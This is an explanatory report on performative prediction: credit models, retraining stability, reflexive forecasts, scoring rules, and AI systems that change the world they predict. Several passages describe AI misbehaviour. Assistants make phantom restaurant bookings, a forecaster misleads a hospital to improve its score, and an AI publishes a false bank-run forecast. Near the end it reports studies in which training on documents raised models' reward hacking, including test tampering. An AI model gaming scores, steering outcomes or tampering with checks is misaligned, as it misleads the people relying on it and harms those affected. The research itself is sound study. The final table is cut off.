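Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To give the coin a meaning, suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size, A and B, and wants to predict who will repay. Before it has a model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay. The model has a single parameter, and forecasts a repayment probability of 0.5 + θ for A and 0.5 − θ for B. Borrowers with better forecasts get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay, so the actual probabilities become

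A: 0.5 + μ + εθ  B: 0.5 − μ − εθ

where μ = 0.2 is the difference that exists anyway and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the response to the forecast. The loss is the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0.

Training on the bank's old records gives θ = μ = 0.2. The resulting forecasts of 70% and 30% match the old records exactly, but once the bank acts on them, 74% of A and 26% of B repay. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and further rounds approach the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the bank's forecasts of 75% and 25% match the proportions that repay.

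The stable point isn't the optimum, though. For this example the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast for A | A's actual repayment | Loss on old records | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
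| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

A fixed-world test of the first model would give a loss of 0.21, but the true loss is 0.194. The test overestimates the loss because the feedback is reinforcing. The forecasts widen the difference between the groups, which makes borrowers easier to predict. Balancing feedback would make the test underestimate the loss. For example, if the bank helped its worst-rated borrowers with budgeting, ε might be −0.2. The same model would then produce repayment rates of 66% and 34%, and its loss would be 0.226 instead of 0.21.

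### Why low error is no proof of a good effect

Of the three models, the optimal one predicts worst on the old data but best on the data produced when it is used. Its forecasts are still wrong on average, since it gives group A an 83.3% chance of repaying and only 76.7% do. It does well because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' repayment rates further apart.

To show this, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split performative risk into two parts. One is the model's loss on current data, which a developer lowers by learning. The other is the change in loss from moving the world to a new distribution, which they call steering. If the old records are the current data, the first model's risk of 0.194 is its loss of 0.210 on those records minus 0.016 from steering. The optimal model's risk of 0.183 is 0.228 minus 0.044, so its larger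 reduction from steering outweighs its poorer fit.

The optimal model matters a great deal to borrowers because it lowers group B's repayment rate from 30% to 23.3% and raises group A's by the same amount. The total number of defaults doesn't change, but the bank has moved some of them from group A to group B, and its loss function doesn't penalize that shift.

In medicine, a model's measured accuracy can fall when its predictions help patients and rise when they harm them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two uses of prediction in hospitals. In one, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange extra follow-up, and the patient stays well, so the prediction looks wrong in the hospital's records. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. That prediction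 looks correct in the records, although it may have caused the death.

Researchers have measured steering most directly in online search. *Performative power* measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour through its predictions. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the idea to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who used observational data to estimate the effect of an advertisement's position. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to the second-slot average of about 0.0233, an increase of roughly 21%. Suppose a click-prediction model puts one of two equally appealing advertisements in the first slot and the other in the second. The next batch of data will show about 0.0281 clicks per showing for the first and 0.0233 for the second, and the model will seem to have picked the better advertisement.

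Observational estimates of this kind depend on separating the effect of an item's position from that of its quality, because search companies tend to put good results first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) avoided this difficulty in *An engine not a camera* by running an experiment. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results in the background, imitating updates to the search algorithm, and collected tens of thousands of clicks. Because the arrangements were random, any consistent difference in clicks between them had to come from the arrangement. Few AI deployments include an experiment like this, so developers usually can't tell how much of a model's success comes from steering people's behavior rather than predicting it.

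### When retraining settles down

Retraining worked quickly in the bank example because borrowers responded only weakly to the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always converges to a single stable point when

ε < γ/β

In this general condition, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can change for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Change in the data is measured by the "earth mover's distance". If each distribution were a heap of soil, this would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much soil moves and how far.

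The other two symbols describe the loss, which is like a bowl with the best model for the current data at the bottom. γ is the bowl's minimum curvature, known as strong convexity. A small shift in the data barely moves the bottom of a steep bowl, but can move the bottom of a shallow one a long way. β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how much the bowl's slope can change when an example or a parameter changes. For a given γ, a smaller β means that new data can move the best model less.

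Together these give a bound on each round of retraining. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most εβ/γ. Later papers call this ratio ρ. When ρ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point. In the bank example, each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth of what it was, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002.

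All three properties are necessary for the guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues describe a loss with no curvature whose only stable point is 0. Retraining on it alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the world responds to the model. Engineers can add curvature by penalising large parameters, which makes retraining settle sooner but may make the final model less accurate. If the bank added a penalty of θ² to its loss, its stable point would drop from 0.25 to about 0.11, and it would forecast a 61% repayment rate for group A when the actual rate was 72%.

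### Decisions at a cutoff

The convergence condition requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Many organisations break this condition by acting when a forecast crosses a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, a forecast of 49.9% can have a very different effect from one of 50.1%.

In an extreme case, the model gives all pupils the same forecast, the extra help always works, and nobody graduates without it. If the model forecasts 0, everyone gets help and graduates. After retraining, it forecasts 1, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next retraining returns the forecast to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics, without the school example, to show that a stable point may not exist.

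The optimal forecast is exactly one half. Under this forecast, nobody graduates if the school helps only pupils below the cutoff, but everyone does if it also helps pupils at the cutoff. The loss is 0.25 in both cases.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to predict their risk of dropping out (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and models in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as evidence that cutoffs matter in practice. They report a jump in the likelihood of graduation at the cutoff, with pupils on the side with worse forecasts more likely to graduate.

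The reason is less clear, because the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. An analyst predicting the effect of a new model would therefore see a jump in the data without knowing what response caused it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines who graduates.

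### Retraining can lead to the worst model

Even when retraining converges, it may converge on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together if the world's response is weak enough and the loss doesn't change too fast with the data. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that stable models can perform badly, by constructing a problem whose only stable point has the highest performative risk of any available model.

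In their example, deploying model θ produces the data value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting the first into the second gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Retraining converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and 0 becomes the worst choice of θ. Suppose γ and β are both 1, ε is 0.75, and θ can be anything from −1 to 1. Each round of retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75. The table adds 1 to every loss to keep the numbers positive, which changes nothing else.

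| Round of retraining | θ | Loss on the data available before release | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | – | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.911 | 0.956 |

Every update passes its test. In the first round, the developer compares the new model's test loss of 0.719 with the current model's 0.750 and releases the new model, but its loss after release is 0.859. In the second round, 0.842 looks like an improvement on 0.859, and the loss after each release keeps rising towards 1. The starting model was one of the two best available (the other is −1). With a wider range of models, the difference between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

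Miller and colleagues chose the example to prove a point, and retraining helped in the bank's case. But the example shows that a developer can't establish progress by checking that each version beats the last on current data. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. They propose estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk, which requires anticipating the response to a model instead of repeatedly retraining after it.

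### Strong effects, mixtures and outside change

When ρ is above 1, retraining can fail, and for several years it was unclear whether a cleverer method would succeed. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that finding a stable point in this case is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, and computer scientists doubt that an efficient method for finding one exists. The result holds even when ρ is only slightly above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

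This result concerns the hardest cases. Someone setting only one parameter could find a stable point by searching along a line. But the result means that a model with many parameters may fail to settle because of the problem itself, and more computing power may not fix that.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by letting the developer choose at random among several models for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. They prove, without assuming anything about how the world responds, that a developer can always build one from a "no-regret" learning method. Regret is how much worse a sequence of models did than the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret method drives the average regret per round towards zero. If the developer saves the model from each round and picks among them with equal probability,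 the mixture's distance from perfect stability is at most that average regret.

In the school with the cutoff, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch stops the wild swings. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching one half. About half of the year groups get help and graduate, while the other half do neither. This mixture is stable and its prediction error is close to the lowest possible, but the school would do far better for its pupils by helping everyone.

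Building a mixture this way can require a great many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number to roughly n × log(1/δ), where n is the number of parameters and δ is the departure from stability the developer will accept. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small. When ρ is 1 or less, the developer can average the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

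These guarantees depend on the loss being convex, or bowl-shaped. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex problem in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least a quarter of a unit of loss. Training losses for large neural networks aren't convex in the networks' parameters, so the guarantees don't transfer directly to language models.

So far the model has been the only thing changing the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that would have happened anyway. In their framework the data at time t come from

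Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

where Pₜ is the part of the world that ignores the model and αₜ is its share. In the hospital from earlier in the report, a new strain of flu would belong to Pₜ and the loss of pharmacists to D(θ).

Outside influences make retraining more stable in one way, because the model moves only part of the data. If half the data never respond to the model, the other half can respond twice as strongly before retraining becomes unstable. But outside influences also move the stable point, and Lee and Zrnic show that the excess loss from tracking it grows with the total distance it moves. Retraining on recent data keeps up with slow changes but does badly with fast, erratic ones. Retraining doesn't require knowing whether the flu or the model caused a change, but a risk analyst who wants to know the model's effect has to separate the two.

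### Worlds with memory

Under the original distribution map, the same model always produces the same data distribution, whatever came before it. This is reasonable for drivers, who choose a route each morning, but not for a hospital that has dismissed half its pharmacists, because it would need time to replace them.

"Stateful" performative prediction, which Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced in 2022, lets the data depend on the whole history of deployments. Suppose the bank's borrowers adjust gradually, each year closing half the remaining gap between their current circumstances and those the bank's forecasts will eventually produce. If the bank keeps its first model, with θ = 0.2, the loss is 0.202 after one year and 0.198 after two, and it approaches 0.194. A measurement at the end of the first year would capture half of the full effect. The effect would also take time to fade if the bank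 withdrew the model. A year after the bank returned to giving everyone the same forecast, 72% of group A would repay, compared with 70% before the bank had a model.

Farina and Perdomo extend their stable mixtures to worlds with memory, which helps a developer who wants the updates to settle. The guarantee still compares the mixture with other models on the data that actually arose. A different model might have led to a different history, in which the hospital kept its pharmacists, and the comparison can't measure how well that model would have done.

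### From predictors to systems that act

The bank's model produces a number, and the bank decides what to do with it. But AI systems increasingly act on their own, by making purchases, booking appointments or running code. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that developers still build and test such systems as if nobody would react to them.

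The standard theory of acting systems describes the world as a set of states. A transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. This rule doesn't depend on π, the system's policy for choosing actions. Trivedi and colleagues point out that after deployment, people, organisations and other programs observe the policy and adapt to it. The system then faces a transition rule that depends on its policy, Pπ(s′ | s, a), so an action that used to get one response now gets another. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference between performance on historical data and performance in use the train-test-deploy gap.

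Trivedi and colleagues imagine AI assistants that make phantom restaurant bookings to improve their users' chances of a table. Suppose a city has 1,000 tables on a Friday night and 900 parties who want one. An assistant that holds three tables and cancels two at the last minute will do very well in a trial with a few users, since there are tables to spare. If all 900 parties use it, the first 333 hold 999 tables, 567 parties can't book, and 666 tables stand empty unless the cancellations come in time. In their scenario, restaurants respond by overbooking and pricing algorithms respond to demand that doesn't exist, even though each assistant works exactly as its developer intended.

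In principle, the transition rule only seems to change because the description of the state leaves things out. If s included every restaurant's booking policy and every diner's habits, P could stay fixed. Adding these details to the state is much like adding memory to the distribution map. In practice, no developer can record all of them, and some people respond to what they expect a system to do before it has done anything, as Lucas's firms did with tax credits.

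Trivedi and colleagues divide the adaptation into three kinds. First, people change their behaviour. For example, students reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, and pilots who rely on autopilot lose some of their flying skill. Second, institutions change their practices. Once employers screen applications by algorithm, candidates rewrite their CVs and recruiters revise their criteria. Third, other algorithms adapt. Trivedi and colleagues cite work by Calvano and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

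These channels work at different speeds. A company can update a model in days, while people take weeks or months to change their routines and legislation can take years. A month-long pilot might therefore show how rival software responds but miss how regulators respond.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that a system that aggressively exploits patterns in past data undermines itself, because it gives others a reason to change those patterns. This is convincing for the restaurant bookings, where the restaurants lose money and can respond, but less so as a general rule. The bank's forecasts strengthened the pattern they were based on, because the borrowers in group B had no way to resist a higher interest rate. Whether exploitation undermines itself probably depends on whether the people it harms notice and can respond.

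Their warning about lock-in doesn't depend on that rule. Perdomo and colleagues' condition guarantees one stable point, but when a model's effects are stronger than it allows, there can be several, some much worse than others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the timing and scale of a release, or even its interface design, could determine which one a society reaches. Habits and shared infrastructure might then make it hard or impossible to leave. In another of their imagined cases, radiologists come to rely on an AI system and lose the skill to spot its mistakes. They approve its suggestions, which then become its training data, and its measured accuracy could look excellent throughout.

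### The limits for catastrophic risk

The definition of performative risk carries over easily from prediction errors to catastrophes, but most methods for reducing it are much harder to transfer because they involve deploying a model, observing what happens and trying again.

Farina and Perdomo remark that even a large social media platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula gives about 460 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. At three dozen a year, that would take nearly 13 years. A frontier language model has far more parameters, and its developer releases new versions much less often.

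The distribution map is also mostly unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who understood it well enough to simulate it could do all the retraining in the simulation instead of experimenting on the real world. But the simulation's accuracy would depend on its assumptions about how people respond. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of loan applications, they started from a real credit dataset but had to specify the applicants' reactions themselves.

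Catastrophes are also rare, which makes a change in their probability hard to detect. Suppose a deployment raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher rate, so such a decade would be very weak evidence that the deployment had not raised the risk. An analyst would detect a change much sooner in the number of attempted attacks or the share of errors that reviewers catch, and these are the parts of the map that an analyst has some hope of estimating.

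Finally, the guarantees for mixtures concern average loss over many rounds and assume that no single loss exceeds a fixed limit. In a run of 1,000 rounds, one disaster at that limit adds only a thousandth of the limit to the average. Averaging is sensible for bad loans, which a bank can absorb while it improves its model, but wrong for a loss that kills many people or prevents any later round.

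## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

The bank's credit model changed repayment rates because the bank acted on the model's predictions. A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody deploys a model, because people read it and change their plans. An AI risk assessment can have this effect when companies, governments or attackers change their plans in response to it.

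A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts. It is self-fulfilling if publication moves events towards the forecast, and self-defeating if publication moves them away.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 a rumour spreads that a healthy bank can't pay its depositors. The depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy is false at the start, but whoever spread the rumour can still point to the bank's failure as proof.

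A warning can also prevent the event it forecasts if people act on it. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give the example of a forecast that Covid cases will surge. Governments respond with social distancing or vaccination, and the surge doesn't come. The forecaster then looks wrong, and critics may decide that the precautions were unnecessary.

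### Why some forecast usually comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public reacts to them. Two papers answered this in 1954. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls, which can draw voters to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with economic forecasts, such as those of prices. Both papers showed that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be right.

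The argument uses a response function, r(p), which gives the actual probability of an event if forecast p is announced. It is the distribution map for a single yes-or-no event. A forecast is consistent if r(p) = p, so that it is correct once announced.

Suppose the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. The actual probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. The 1954 papers used fixed-point theorems from topology, which extend the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

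Imagine an agency that publishes the chance of a cyber attack blacking out a region in the coming year. The higher the forecast, the more the grid's operators spend on defence, and the actual risk is

r(p) = 0.4(1 − p)

An analyst who ignores the operators' reaction announces a 40% risk, and their extra spending lowers it to 24%. If the agency announces 24% instead, the operators spend less and the risk is 30.4%. The announced risk p matches the actual risk when p = 0.4(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4/1.4, or about 28.6%.

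The agency would reach this number by revising its forecast repeatedly, as the bank did by retraining, because each error is 40% as large as the one before. If people react so sharply that revision doesn't shrink the errors, the agency has to know how they will react, since the theorem guarantees only that the right number exists. Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that if a forecaster can predict an event correctly in private, a correct public forecast is also possible.

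The 28.6% is the risk after everyone has responded to the forecast. An operator could easily misread it as low enough to skip the extra spending, even though the figure already assumes that operators take such precautions.

There can also be more than one consistent forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts bank runs, with the response function

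r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The newspaper would be right if it printed 10%, 60% or 90%. If it kept correcting its forecast, a starting figure of 50% would fall to 10%, and one of 70% would rise to 90%. A newspaper that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank from failing.

### When no single forecast is consistent

The 1954 argument fails if the response to the forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the risk is 40%, but the government orders emergency measures that cut it to 10% whenever the agency announces 30% or more. Any forecast below 30% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

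The agency can still be right on average if it chooses at random between two announcements on either side of the cutoff. For example, across 300 similar regions, it could announce 29.9% for about two-thirds and 30% for the rest.

| Announcement | Regions | Actual risk | Expected blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9% | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Both together | 300 | 30% | 90 |

The forecasts and the outcomes both average almost exactly 30%. But grouping the regions by announced forecast shows that the event occurred in 40% of the regions given a 29.9% forecast and in only 10% of those given a 30% forecast.

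In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a result much like Farina and Perdomo's for mixtures of models. No matter how abruptly people respond to forecasts, a learning algorithm can find a randomised forecaster whose predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of cases. Halving the forecaster's error takes four times as many observations. The guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so it doesn't cover one that sharply separates a forecast of 29.9% from one of 30%.

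Perdomo also shows that forecasts that are right on average can, like stable models, be the worst available. In his example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely when it is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% will be right on average, but the event then has about a 50% chance of happening and the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% makes the event's probability 1% and reduces the squared error to 0.01.

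Perdomo objects that the accurate forecast leaves the event unpredictable. In the power grid example, it has a more serious consequence. If the agency announced 30% for every region, each forecast would be 20 points too high, but there would be 30 blackouts instead of 90, so an agency that cared about preventing blackouts would choose the inaccurate forecast.

Randomising also helps little with an event that can happen only once. The errors cancel out over 300 regions, but a forecaster who announces the chance of a global catastrophe makes one announcement and sees one outcome, so there are no other errors to cancel against.

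### Risk measures that markets follow

Finance has a harder version of the problem, because firms have to act on the forecast whether or not they believe it. Danielsson and Shin call the risk that traders create by reacting to one another "endogenous risk." A bank's standard risk measure leaves this risk out. It estimates how much the bank could lose in a day if prices move about as much as they have recently, and the bank has to keep that possible loss under a limit.

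Suppose 50 firms each limit their typical daily loss to £10 million. When share prices typically move 2% a day, each firm can hold £500 million of shares. Bad news raises the typical movement to 2.5%, so each firm must cut its holding to £400 million. Each firm's risk model assumes that selling £100 million of shares won't affect the price, which would be true if only one firm sold. But together they sell £5 billion, so prices drop, the measured movement rises to 3%, and every firm must cut its holding again, to £333 million.

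A high reading therefore helps to cause the turbulence it measures. A low reading allows firms to hold more shares. If prices moved only 1% a day, the same limit would let each firm hold £1 billion, so firms would have the most shares to sell in a panic just when the measure showed the least risk.

Danielsson and Shin's examples include the crash of 19 October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Many funds were using "portfolio insurance", a trading rule that limits losses by selling as prices fall. The rule protects one fund as long as others are willing to buy, but when many funds followed it at once, their selling pushed prices down further. An AI safety rating could have a similar effect if insurers, regulators and customers all relied on it, because a low-risk rating would encourage many organisations to connect the same model to important systems.

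### Do AI forecasts speed up AI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, applies the idea to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review argues that forecasts of an early arrival attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while forecasts of a late one may discourage investment or make people complacent. It doesn't measure either effect.

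Their best evidence comes from computer chips. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace. The US industry's 1994 technology roadmap used Moore's law as its baseline, which helped firms, investors and governments plan together.

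This is good evidence that a forecast influenced plans, though it doesn't show how much more slowly chips would have improved without the forecast. AGI forecasts are also probably less useful as a shared target. An equipment maker could use Moore's law to work out roughly what chip companies would need and when, but a supplier can't work out what to build from a forecast of AGI by 2030.

Published scenarios could speed up AI development or slow it down. *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research and design their own successors. An investor might read it as a reason to put more money into the leading companies, and a government as a reason to race its rivals or to slow everyone down. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence than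 it looks.

Most claims about the effect of such writing are anecdotes. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, includes the claim that the blog Slate Star Codex significantly influenced several leading AI companies. It also quotes Amodei's remark that belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling. Founders may well remember an essay that impressed them, but they might have started their company without reading it.

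Better evidence is hard to get, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why. If a forecaster always makes the same forecast from the same facts, no amount of past data can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the facts. The data can help separate them if the forecasts also vary for some other reason, such as deliberate randomness, or rounding that gives nearly identical cases different forecasts.

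AI timelines have no such variation. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and gave researchers a reason to shorten their forecasts and investors a reason to spend more, so forecasts and spending would have moved together even if neither had affected the other. Forecasts plausibly influence AI development, but nobody has established how much, or whether they speed it up or slow it down overall.

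### How to score a warning that people heeded

Suppose the agency announces a 40% risk of a blackout, the government orders its emergency measures, and the risk falls to 10%. Nine times out of ten there is no blackout, and the agency looks alarmist. The average squared error of its forecast is 0.18, and a critic can point out that a forecast of 10% would have had an error of 0.09 on the same outcomes. But the critic is holding the world fixed. If the agency had announced 10%, the government would have done nothing, the risk would have stayed at 40%, and the error would have been 0.33.

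The agency could avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each response, such as 40% without emergency measures and 10% with them. Both numbers can be right whatever the government does. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for AI because a government given only a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether its actions would change that chance.

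Boeken and colleagues show that this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. For Covid, conditioning on a government order to close schools and offices wouldn't be enough if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home by choice, because the number of cases without an order would still depend on the forecast. The forecaster would also have to condition on people's own caution. Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about cause and effect. If governments order closures mainly when an outbreak is already severe, cases may be higher with closures than without them, even though closures reduce cases.

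Even with better conditions, only one of the forecasts can be tested, because only one response happens. The government acted, so nobody will ever find out whether the risk would have been 40% without its measures.

A forecaster can exploit this influence to get a better score. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a hospital picks whichever of two treatments has the better forecast. Half of patients recover with treatment A and a quarter with treatment B. An honest forecaster gets A chosen and has an average squared error of 0.25, because each patient's recovery is as hard to predict as a coin toss. If the forecaster falsely claims that A works only 20% of the time but forecasts B correctly, the hospital picks B and half as many patients recover. The forecaster's average squared error falls to 0.19, and the false forecast is never tested because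 no one receives A.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general and offer two remedies. The hospital could score the forecaster on how well patients do, so that both want the same treatment chosen. If the hospital knows that one treatment is better by at least some minimum amount, it can add a small bonus for accuracy without tempting the forecaster to mislead it. Alternatively, it could estimate how unpredictable each outcome is and subtract that from the forecaster's error. An honest forecaster would then score equally well with either treatment and have nothing to gain by lying.

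The second remedy requires at least two patients on each treatment the hospital uses, and more patients would make the estimate less noisy. It suits medicine better than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even in medicine, it only removes the motive to lie about a treatment that nobody receives. To detect such a lie, the hospital would have to choose treatments partly at random. No sensible government would ignore disaster warnings at random to check whether they were true.

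### Why a good score can reward steering

Forecasting contests usually use a "proper" scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) shows that when it does, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and describes a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in his model.

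As with the bank's credit model, an exaggerated forecast can score well by making the event easier to predict. A small exaggeration incurs a very small penalty, because the penalty depends on the square of the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, but the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore nearly always improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a consistent one.

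For the first power grid, where the risk is 0.4(1 − p), the consistent forecast of 28.6% has an expected squared error of 0.204. Announcing 33.3% lowers the error to 0.200, although the actual risk is then 26.7%. Exaggerating the risk does some good here because it persuades the operators to spend more on defence, but in the bank-run example it is disastrous.

| Newspaper's forecast of a bank run | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
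|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that the bank will certainly suffer a run. An AI that cared only about its score would publish that forecast, even if it had no wish to harm the bank.

To see how far off such forecasts would be in general, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The response functions were artificial, so this shows only that the errors needn't be tiny.

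For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the reward for precision then varies enormously, and an expert might earn millions of dollars for it near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Repeated retraining works better because it treats the outcomes of the last forecast as given, so the forecaster is not rewarded for changing them. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a consistent forecast. This deliberate use of the fixed-world assumption makes the forecaster safer, but it can still settle on a bad forecast, as the newspaper would if it started at 70%.

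Ordinary language-model training has the same protection, because the model learns to predict text that people have already written, and its predictions can't change that text. A model would have an incentive to steer events if a developer rewarded it for the accuracy of forecasts that people read and acted on before the outcome.

### Does writing about bad AI make AI worse?

Warnings about AI can also reach AI systems directly, as training data. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include news reports of deceptive chatbots, research on AI risk and novels about murderous computers. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model might draw on that material to work out how an AI assistant behaves. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), drew attention to this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. "Misalignment"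 means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If the hypothesis is right, some forecasts of misaligned AI are self-fulfilling because models are trained on them.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested in early 2025 whether training a model on descriptions of a behavior changes how often the model does it. Reward hacking means getting a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks a program. They generated one set of documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another that said it never did this. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. In the largest model they trained, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while training on the second set instead lowered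 it to 3.5%.

The researchers then gave a smaller model more realistic further training, of the kind that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. This removed nearly all the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as tampering with tests, but small increases in milder reward hacking sometimes remained. The experiment also used training text far more concentrated on this one subject than usual, with up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) about it.

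Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to normal conditions by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers asked them 4,174 questions, each offering a well-behaved and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from sources that included *AI 2027*, so that scenario has had at least one documented effect on how researchers test AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

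| Training data | Questions that the added documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
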